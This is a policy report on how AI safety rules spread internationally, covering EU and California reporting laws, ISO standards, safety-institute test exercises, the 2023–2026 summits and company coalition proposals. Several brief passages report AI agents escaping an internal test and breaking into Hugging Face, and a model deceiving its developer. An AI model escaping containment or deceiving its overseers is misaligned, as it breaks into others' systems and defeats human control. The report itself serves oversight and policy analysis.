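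Making separate versions of a model for different countries is expensive when the rules concern training. If a regulator banned certain biological data from training, a company that wanted two versions would have to split them early and train both, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". Security rules are also hard to follow in only one country, because thieves can take a model's files from whichever data centre protects them least. But developers add many safeguards after training, such as filters on what users ask and what the model answers, and can vary these by country at little expense.

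Only part of an incident-reporting rule reaches other countries. To meet the EU's five-day deadline, a developer needs logs, people who watch them and a way to trace what an agent did. It would gain little by building these for Europe alone, since a breach may begin anywhere. But the developer can notify the EU of an incident without notifying Brazil or Kenya. Requirements tied to EU market access therefore leave developers better prepared for incidents in other countries too, but do not provide those countries' governments with any information.

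Other countries can get information about AI incidents by passing their own reporting laws. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California did the same that September. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when AI models cause serious harm within their borders, so there should be demand for reporting rules they can copy.

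Foreign governments sometimes copy one detail of a national standard without adopting the rest. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government if they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, and so does the decree that implements South Korea's AI Basic Act.

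### One company procedure for every country

A developer can carry a standard abroad by adopting it as company policy. In the main example, US developers signed a European code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer is listed.

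The companies had practical reasons to sign. The AI Act binds them whether or not they sign, and the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Some signed reluctantly. xAI called the Code's copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", and Google warned of unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

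Once a company has written a procedure to meet EU rules, it can reuse much of that procedure in other countries. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a single public document designed around specific regulatory duties, sets out the company's methods for risk assessment, model reporting, security and incident response. A regulator in Canada or Brazil could require OpenAI to apply the same procedures there. This would be much easier than inventing a standard, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that its own procedures are unworkable.

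But a company that uses one procedure everywhere does not have to give every government the same information. OpenAI reported the hijacking of the German wiki to the EU, although TNW could not establish which obligation applied, since nobody had shown measurable harm. A company might be less forthcoming in a country where no law requires a report and filing one could bring a lawsuit.

To reduce that fear, the European Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to European data-breach rules, under which a notification does not automatically lead to sanctions, but notes that the principle may not hold in practice. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests but has no equivalent statement about wrongdoing. A country that wants companies to report more than the law requires would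 do well to copy the European statement.

### International standards committees

National delegations can also turn a domestic rule into an international standard. At ISO and the IEC this takes six stages:

1. A national body proposes a standard, and the committee's members vote on whether to start. Several must also promise to supply experts.
2. A working group writes a draft.
3. The committee's members comment on it until they broadly agree.
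4. All national members receive the draft and have 12 weeks to vote. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.
5. If the text has changed technically, members hold a final vote lasting eight weeks.
6. ISO and the IEC publish the standard.

The whole process usually takes about three years, so if American delegates proposed a standard for AI incident reports in January 2027, it would probably be published around the start of 2030. Regional committees are not much faster. The European bodies that write standards for the AI Act missed their original deadline of April 2025.

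Subcommittee 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, works by consensus, so it does best with material its members can accept regardless of their national laws. Its most widely used standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. Outside auditors can certify a company against it, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate covers the company's management procedures and does not mean its models have passed a safety test.

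An incident standard could succeed in the same way. Delegates could agree on what a report should contain, how to grade severity and what counts as a near miss. Each legislature would still set its own deadlines and decide who receives the reports. NIST has named incident response and recovery plans as a subject ready for standardisation. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that such plans suit a process that includes both the United States and China, because they can build trust without the two governments having to agree on how much risk to accept.

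A good ISO standard could bring California's and the EU's rules closer together without the two governments negotiating. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards, and California officials must consider such standards when they recommend changes to the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. Signatories of the EU Code also recognise that they may be able to rely on international standards.

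The OECD has moved faster than ISO, publishing a common framework for AI incident reports in February 2025. The law firm Freshfields notes that the EU wants its own incident monitoring to match that framework where possible. The Commission stated this aim in draft guidance on high-risk uses of AI, such as medical or hiring systems. That guidance does not cover the separate duty on developers of the most advanced models.

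ISO and the IEC earn money by selling their standards, so a small regulator or an independent researcher may have to pay to read a published standard that affects them. Safety institutes do not depend on sales, so they could publish their standards for free.

### The trade rule

International standards have some legal force through the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete. A member can depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or national security.

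Peru used this rule against the European Union in 2002. The EU let sellers use the name "sardines" for only one species, which lives mainly in European waters. An international food standard allowed the name for other species too if the label gave their origin or type. The WTO's judges ruled that the EU should have based its regulation on that standard, and the EU changed the regulation.

The rule would do much less for incident reporting. It applies to goods, and most people use frontier models through an internet service. It also concerns product characteristics and production methods, and a duty to notify a government is neither. The rule could matter more for robots or medical devices that contain AI. Even then, a country that lost a case could stall it by appealing, because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since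 2019.

### The network of safety institutes

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute belong to a wider group of state-backed AI safety institutes. In May 2024, ten governments and the EU agreed in Seoul to work together on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met that November in San Francisco, with the United States as chair. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

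In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the American institute's had six months earlier. It also describes the members' joint work fairly well, since they have run the same tests and compared results.

The network presented its first joint exercise at the San Francisco meeting. American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The tests covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts when it answered from a supplied text. The institutes found that small differences in test setup could change the score.

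Singapore led the second exercise, which covered ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about topics such as privacy and violent crime. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, so a country that relied on English results could overestimate how safe a model was for its own citizens. The testers also found that grades from human judges and from an AI model did not always match.

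The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Participants concentrated on how to run such tests, not on which model did best. Testers need to examine the record of an agent's actions as well as the final result, because an agent can complete a task safely by luck or fail it for reasons unrelated to its safeguards. The published list of participants included Kenya, Canada and the European Commission but not the United States.

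These exercises are useful and cheap, but the network cannot require a developer to hand over a model, and its members do not have to act on a bad result. China is not a member.

The laws do not provide for sharing incident reports through the network, though it would be a natural place to do so. Under SB 53, California officials may pass a report to the state legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, but the law does not list foreign authorities. If a report mattered to Japan, California could send it to Washington, and CAISI could then tell its Japanese counterpart, but no law requires either step. The EU also treats what companies send the AI Office as confidential. Other countries can count only on a yearly summary of anonymised incidents, which California must produce from 2027.

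### Accepting another country's tests

Aviation shows how mutual recognition works. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the United States and the European Union rely on each other's certification of aircraft. When Boeing designs an airliner, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks the design first. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency then decides which findings to accept and which features to examine itself, and issues its own certificate. Manufacturers avoid most of a second review, but the European agency can still refuse to certify the design.

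When one country recognizes another's safety checks, it can also adopt that country's mistakes, as Europe did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing, and the European agency had largely relied on the FAA. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. European officials then reviewed critical systems themselves and let the aircraft fly again two months after the Americans did. Britain could adopt an American mistake in the same way if it accepted a CAISI test that had missed a dangerous ability.

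Medical device regulators cooperate in a more modest way that might suit AI better. In the Medical Device Single Audit Program, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and Brazil accept one audit of a manufacturer's quality procedures, but each country still decides for itself whether to approve each device. AI regulators could likewise accept a single audit of a developer's safety procedures and make their own decisions about its models.

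Even close partners can take a long time to accept each other's inspections. The United States and the European Union agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but American regulators began to rely on the European ones only in 2017, after assessing the inspectorates of individual member states.

SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as California's rules. The office cannot do the same for a foreign law, so a company that sends the EU's AI Office a detailed report after five days must still send California a short one if both sets of rules cover the incident.

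The state could fix this by adding "or foreign" to the clause, but it would have to limit the change to incidents that both texts cover. Otherwise a developer that followed only the European rules might not have to tell anyone about a model that had deceived it without doing harm. The duplication is a small burden for a company with a legal department. Recognizing foreign tests would save far more time, since tests may take weeks and need expert staff.

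### Whose interests the standard carries

Governments have reason to read a foreign law closely before adopting its text. SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it lets companies remove information from their published documents to protect the national security of the United States. Both provisions make sense in an American law, but a country that copied them word for word would exempt a foreign government's activities and make no allowance for its own national security.

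An exporter's interests can also shape an international standard before anyone votes on it. Industry experts do much of the drafting in international committees, and OpenAI takes part in subcommittee 42. Companies know the technology best, so excluding them would produce worse standards. But a small country that cannot afford to send experts will mostly choose between texts that others wrote. CAISI says it aims for American dominance in international standards, which will not reassure such a country.

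American officials make a similar complaint about Europe. Bertuzzi reported that the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. Bradford answers the wider charge of protectionism by pointing out that the winners in the Commission's competition cases against American technology firms were usually other American companies, including some that had complained to the Commission. That is a fair reply about competition law, but it proves little about the AI Act, which was written later and for other purposes.

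Others worry that American rules are too weak for other countries to adopt. CyberScoop's *Critics warn America's 'move fast' AI strategy* quotes Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House. Daniel thinks American regulation falls well short of what places such as Europe expect, and that the United States may end up "being forced to play the follower". Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, hopes that allies will work within a system that Americans create. That depends on the United States strengthening its rules, because an ally with stricter rules has little reason to adopt looser ones.

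The Hugging Face case supports Daniel's position on incident reporting, because a country that had copied SB 53 would have had no right to a report from OpenAI. The following month, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Other countries could still copy California's reporting duty, which covers any frontier model a developer has trained, released or not. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. The European rules cover many more kinds of incident but may not apply to a model that never goes on sale. A third country could write a better law than either by combining the European list of incidents and deadlines with California's coverage of unreleased models.

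## What American advocacy adds, and what happens without it

Whether an AI safety agreement needs the United States depends partly on what counts as an agreement. Governments can sign a declaration without the United States, and groups of them did so twice in the autumn of 2026. They have more trouble binding the companies that build frontier models, because most of those companies are subject first to American law.

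Suppose six American companies, three Chinese companies and one French company build the leading models. If every country except the United States and China joined a treaty, only the French company would be subject to it at home. If the United States joined too, seven companies would be. The European Union can also regulate what the American companies sell in Europe, but its rules may not cover models they keep for their own use.

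### Where American influence comes from

Jurisdiction over the developers is the most direct source of influence, but an administration can use it for purposes other than safety. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that the Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. After Amodei's September essay on pacing, Trump named him and wrote that the administration already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. An executive who wants stricter international rules therefore has some reason to be careful about asking for them.

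The United States also has most of the AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the capacity in a sample of leading AI supercomputers, and China 15%. The sample covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and both countries have built a great deal since.

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced chips in these machines, and American export rules can apply to foreign factories that use American technology. But the supply also depends on other countries. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, South Korean firms provide much of the memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the equipment that prints the finest circuits. Washington needs these countries' cooperation to control the supply, and they could ask for something in return.

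Some safety tests require secret knowledge. To find out whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, a tester must know which answers are correct. American law treats most information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, so the US government can run tests that a private laboratory or a small country cannot. But Britain and France have their own nuclear weapons and experts, so they could do some of this work without American help.

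Close allies already share intelligence with the United States, which would make it easier to pass on a warning about a dangerous model. Sharing intelligence has not made them follow American AI policy. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a summit statement in February 2025, but it signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026 without the Americans.

Finally, Washington can offer chips and models to countries that cooperate and withhold them from those that don't, but using this power encourages other governments to look for alternatives. When export controls led Anthropic to make two of its models unavailable for several weeks, customers abroad could see how easily they might lose a service they relied on. President Emmanuel Macron of France has argued that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, according to Global Times' *World leaders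 call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

### American backing in 2023 and 2024

The period of American support for international work on AI safety began with the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to keep working together but set no rules for developers. At the summit, the United States announced that it would create its AI Safety Institute, and a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before release.

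American participation made that last promise much more useful. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the new American institute access to their models before release. That autumn, the American and British institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Britain could have asked for access alone, but the companies had more reason to agree when their own government asked too.

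The company commitments made in Seoul in May 2024 were also firmer than most summit texts. The 16 developers that signed, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. South Korea and Britain hosted the summit, so the result does not show how much the United States contributed.

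The United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote in March 2024. China sponsored another that July, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Both resolutions were non-binding, and each country supported the other's.

### From Paris to New Delhi

In February 2025, about sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit. The United States refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Britain also refused, partly because it thought the statement did too little to address national security.

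The statement contained broad principles and little on catastrophic risk. France had chosen a wider agenda of jobs, investment and energy before the summit opened, so the statement's content can't simply be blamed on the American refusal.

The US administration was willing to join a large international statement on AI as long as it imposed no obligations. In February 2026, the United States signed the declaration of the New Delhi summit, which relied on voluntary initiatives, along with China and more than 80 other countries. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

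That month the United States also lost a vote at the UN. The General Assembly had decided in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members, 117 countries were in favour and only the United States and Paraguay were against. American opposition did not stop the panel, but the panel can only report on evidence and has no authority over developers.

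The Assembly scheduled the first Global Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. Every country can take part, but the dialogue ends in a summary by its chairs rather than negotiated rules. The Group of Seven (G7), which includes the United States and six other rich democracies, also met on AI that summer in Evian, France. The signatories of the Paris Declaration later listed the Evian meeting among the efforts that had laid the groundwork for cooperation, according to the text published by the Dutch government.

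### The United Nations in September 2026

On 21 September, a group of leaders published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release by evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when a model crossed a capability threshold.

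By the next day, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had signed the appeal, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Neither the United States nor China supported it. The appeal went further than any summit declaration since Bletchley, but it was a request, and no signatory promised to pass a testing law. It proposed only to "explore" the new institution.

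In his address to the General Assembly on 22 September, Trump dismissed international control of AI, which he called super intelligence, as a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times. He said his government would watch the technology closely and try to keep America's lead safely and responsibly.

The Security Council discussed AI the following day at France's invitation. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also suggested building ways to verify what states and companies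 were doing.

Kratsios replied for the United States that rapid progress was no reason to pause. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report for China's state news agency, also summarised the other governments' positions. France wanted countries to write rules together within the UN. Britain stressed safety and transparency from companies. Russia said each state should decide on its own controls, and China called for solidarity and equal attention to development and security. These summaries include no specific limit that China would accept.

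Two days after the meeting, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi Jinping's position. By then, the American companies and their government were advocating different things abroad. Altman and Amodei could offer their own companies' cooperation but could not promise that Congress would pass a law or that Google and Meta would go along.

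### The Paris Call

The Paris Declaration of 9 November, also known as the Paris Call, began with six governments: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) listed them with ten companies and said the statement was still open to others. The Dutch version of 10 November added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and no longer listed the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

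The wording changed as well. Canada's version called for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) added verification but did not describe how to do it.

Developers who signed promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This could be valuable, since OpenAI had never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agreed to create a public repository of evaluation results and to clarify who is responsible when large-scale damage crosses borders.

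The Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Developers support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much of the decision to them. If a developer had no shutdown mechanism in 2028, critics could say it had broken the spirit of the Call but not that it had missed a deadline. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

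US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. An American signature might have persuaded more companies to join and committed CAISI to the common evaluation work, but the administration might have asked for weaker language before signing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed without the United States, so a government can get promises from some American developers without Washington's support.

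### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. There, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

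The next day, he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks. He said the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel could help build this cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Both bodies already exist, so governments would not have to spend the year creating a forum.

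Political interest is growing. During the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That figure counts speeches, so it may include leaders who want more computing power as well as those who want mandatory tests.

The Bridgetown participants backed an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also wanted regional pools of AI chips so that poorer countries could have a basic level of computing power. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. A UN framework would probably need to include some of this support to win a broad majority, because an agreement with only tests and limits would give little to countries that have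 no frontier developers.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) noted, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. The General Assembly could adopt a framework by majority over American objections, as it did with the panel. But its resolutions on such matters do not bind states, and independent overseers could inspect an unreleased American model only if its developer or the US government let them.

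### Whether American presence made agreements stronger

| Agreement | United States | Who agreed | Most concrete content |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley, November 2023** | Signed | 28 countries, including China, and the EU | Shared recognition of catastrophic risk |
| **Seoul company commitments, May 2024** | Supported | 16 developers | Safety frameworks before the next summit |
| **Paris statement, February 2025** | Refused | About 60 countries, including China | Broad principles |
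| **New Delhi, February 2026** | Signed | More than 80 countries, including China | Voluntary initiatives |
| **Call for Control, September 2026** | Did not sign | 21 countries and the European Commission | Request for mandatory testing |
| **Paris Call, November 2026** | Took part, did not sign | Nine governments and nine companies | Shutdown mechanisms, with no deadline |

These texts were not consistently stronger when the United States took part. The only firm deadline was set at Seoul, when the United States was supportive, but the United States also signed the weak New Delhi declaration. The September call was more ambitious than either summit declaration the United States signed, perhaps because it did not need American or Chinese approval.

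American participation has even weakened one binding agreement. When governments negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention, the United States and a few others pressed to limit it to public bodies. The final text lets each country decide how to deal with private companies. The United States signed the convention in September 2024, under President Biden, so the problem was not unique to the Trump administration.

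The United States has a better claim to have added something in testing. The American institute obtained early access to models. The network of safety institutes has continued under British coordination, but it cannot demand such access.

While American policy changed, models also became much more capable, several of them broke into outside systems during 2026, and each summit's host had its own priorities. These changes may explain the ambition of the September call better than the American absence does. No one can compare binding international agreements on frontier AI safety made with and without the United States, because none exist.

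### China's diplomacy and the fear of an empty chair

Some American analysts think Washington's absence lets China write the rules. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, list Beijing's initiatives: a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, a capacity-building plan in 2024 and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. At a UN meeting in May 2026, China's vice minister of science and technology promoted his country's role in UN frameworks.

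China presents itself to developing countries as a provider of public goods, and its cheap open-weight models support that message. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that countries that use Chinese models may also adopt Chinese standards, which would make it easier for Chinese companies to sell there and harder for American ones.

The content of those standards might also differ. China's technical rules cover training data, permitted output and registration before release. Wong and Fedasiuk say Chinese officials have treated safety mainly as a matter of regime security. One benchmark from a Chinese government think tank has a category for "sensitive politics", which includes territorial sovereignty and major national policies. If another country adopted that benchmark, a model could lose marks for its answer about a border dispute even if it reliably refused to help build a weapon.

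So far, however, other countries have done more than China to fill the gap on frontier safety. China signed neither the September call nor the Paris Call, and many of the governments that signed are American allies. Wong and Fedasiuk concede that Chinese engagement may be more performance than substance, though they think it still improves Beijing's reputation. Their worry applies better to the UN's capacity-building work, because China has been offering developing countries something they want.

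### Leadership by Europe and middle powers

Other governments plan to continue without waiting for Washington. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 when it holds the presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, so Britain may get a wider agreement there but will find it harder to keep the text strong. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation, also in 2027, according to *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026).

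These countries have more influence than their lack of frontier developers suggests. The European Union can fine companies that sell in its market, and Britain has an experienced testing institute. The Netherlands and Japan, which both signed the Paris Call, make equipment that chip factories cannot easily replace. They could in theory attach safety conditions to sales. But the most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML contain American technology, and Washington could respond with export rules or tariffs. It is hard to imagine allies threatening to cut off American chip supplies over anything less than a severe danger.

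Middle powers are therefore well placed to agree on test methods, incident reports and rules for models sold in their markets. They are much less able to limit what an American or Chinese laboratory does before it sells anything. Amodei's pacing proposals address that earlier stage, which is also when developers risk losing control of a model during training.

### Distrust of American leadership

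Some people outside the United States doubt that American leadership would benefit them. At the General Assembly, Macron said countries must be able to audit models instead of depending "on a handful of private actors". Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. An American standard, however strict, would not satisfy either of them if it relied on tests by American agencies and reports to American officials.

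The American case for taking part in global governance can make this distrust worse. Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to participate partly to protect its companies' position in global markets, and CAISI's stated mission includes American dominance of international standards. These arguments may be persuasive in Washington, but a minister in Nairobi or Jakarta could reasonably conclude that the United States and China are both promoting their own commercial interests.

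The suspicion is stronger for some standards than for others. If a shared test shows that a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, the finding is valuable to Kenya whoever wrote the test, as long as Kenyan experts can check the method. A rule that only the largest American companies can afford to follow would raise more suspicion. Publishing test methods and letting other institutes repeat the tests would reduce the suspicion somewhat, and the United States would give up little by doing so.

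### The administration's case against global governance

The Trump administration's main economic argument is that international controls would slow an industry in which the United States leads. Trump told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". The leading country has the most to lose from a shared limit on the pace of development, so it is reasonable for American officials to examine such limits more sceptically than officials from countries with no frontier developers do.

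The argument that standards slow innovation is weaker for incident reports and shared test methods, which need not delay a model. The administration already accepts some of this work at home, including CAISI's voluntary tests and the outside auditors in the White House accord. It has not explained why comparing results with other governments would slow innovation more than producing them does.

Trump also doubts the warnings and has compared them to warnings about climate change, as Kovac (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. The comparison is imperfect because American oil companies mostly opposed climate limits, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI are asking for rules that would bind them. The companies may also have commercial motives, but these do not make the incidents they have disclosed less real.

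Sovereignty is the administration's other objection. American officials do not want a UN body to decide what an American company may build. Countries without frontier developers can easily outvote those that have them in the General Assembly, and China and Russia would have a say in any UN body. American officials could also point out that a harmful UN rule would be slow to correct.

Most of the proposals of autumn 2026 leave that decision with national governments. The Paris Call refers to standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, and a treaty would bind the United States only if it chose to join. The institution in the September call comes closer to what the administration fears, because it could set standards and summon governments when a model crossed a threshold. The United States could still attend the meeting and refuse to stop the model, but it would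 have to give the other governments its reasons. That would constrain an administration that wants to decide alone, though much less than foreign control would.

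## Designs for a coalition led by the United States

Several AI companies and researchers want the United States to lead a coalition of countries that agree on safety standards and give each other benefits that outsiders do not get. A coalition needs fewer signatures than a UN framework. It could also do more than a declaration, because members could withhold chips, models or trade from countries that stay out. The designs differ on whether China could join and whether a country that ignores the standards would lose anything.

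### Amodei's coalition of democracies

The most ambitious company proposal came from Anthropic's chief executive in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei predicted that AI would probably become the main source of military and economic power. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He therefore wanted democracies to form a coalition covering defence and trade as well as safety.

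Members would share advanced chips and chip-making equipment freely and work together to deny them to adversaries. For the United States, Amodei proposed that outside testers examine the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Coalition members would coordinate such safety rules to make them compatible. They would also pool cyber defences and intelligence, and could align their approval of new medicines so that drugs developed with AI reached patients sooner.

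Each member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposed for the United States. These include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and an end to government surveillance that uses personal data bought in bulk from private companies. The United States itself would not have met these conditions when he wrote.

The coalition would begin with democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards. Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually join as membership became more attractive and staying outside became a greater disadvantage. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. He did not propose a secretariat, a voting rule or a way to expel a member. If the United States and Japan disagreed over whether Vietnam qualified, the country with the most chips to offer would probably decide.

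The United Arab Emirates would be a difficult case. It is not a democracy, but it is building very large data centres with American chips, and it signed the September call for mandatory testing. Without it, the coalition would have less influence over a large amount of computing power. If it joined, other governments might conclude that the condition on repression was negotiable.

### OpenAI's proposals from May to November

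OpenAI has described its preferred arrangement differently at different times. In May, hours before Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, Lehane said the United States could use its lead to build a global body that China might join. Claims Journal reported that one way to start would be to connect CAISI with the safety institutes other countries were creating.

Altman's July version offered countries a clearer incentive. SiliconANGLE reported that his forum would make the technology available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules". Altman also thought the forum could restrain AI laboratories, whose commercial rivalry might lead them to take risks. A country that refused the standards could lose access to the best American models, a serious penalty if its hospitals and banks relied on them. But someone would have to decide who had broken the rules, and the aviation,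 financial and nuclear bodies that Altman cited as examples to follow make such decisions in very different ways.

In August, OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* supported sharing evaluations among the institutes of "democracies and like-minded nations", which seems to exclude China. The company published a more detailed plan on 21 September. According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), the plan would build on the safety institutes of Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Britain. The list includes neither China nor the EU AI Office. CAISI and national industry bodies would run the standard-setting.

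The plan pays special attention to recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's term for AI systems taking on more of the work of developing their own successors. The standards could cover three matters:

1. How to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research AI systems do on their own inside a company.
2. How people should oversee that research, including which automated processes should trigger immediate human review.
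3. How to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

The incident classes would apply both to tests before release and to real-world events, according to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* (Curi, 2026). A shared scale would have been useful in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. Institutes in London and Tokyo could have given the breach the same grade, whether or not the model behind it had been released. Common grades would also help American and Chinese officials, who had just discussed warning each other about incidents that threaten national security.

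Each government would decide whether to adopt the standards and put them into law. OpenAI wrote that they "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". The company sought stricter rules at home, where it was asking Congress to make testing compulsory for the most capable models. Other governments can easily accept such a plan, but they would lose nothing by ignoring every standard.

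On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Governments could hardly make such a limit optional, because developers in any country that declined it could pull ahead.

### The appeal at the G7 summit

The heads of the leading laboratories presented their proposals to governments at a lunch in Evian on 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, while Altman asked for an international forum to set testing standards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). Amodei wanted members to cooperate on access to frontier models and to exclude China from their chip trade. Hassabis proposed "a U.S.-led standards body"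 that would work closely with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Companies have taken up his idea faster than governments have. In September, the three laboratories were planning a self-regulatory body, which AFP traced to a proposal by Hassabis.

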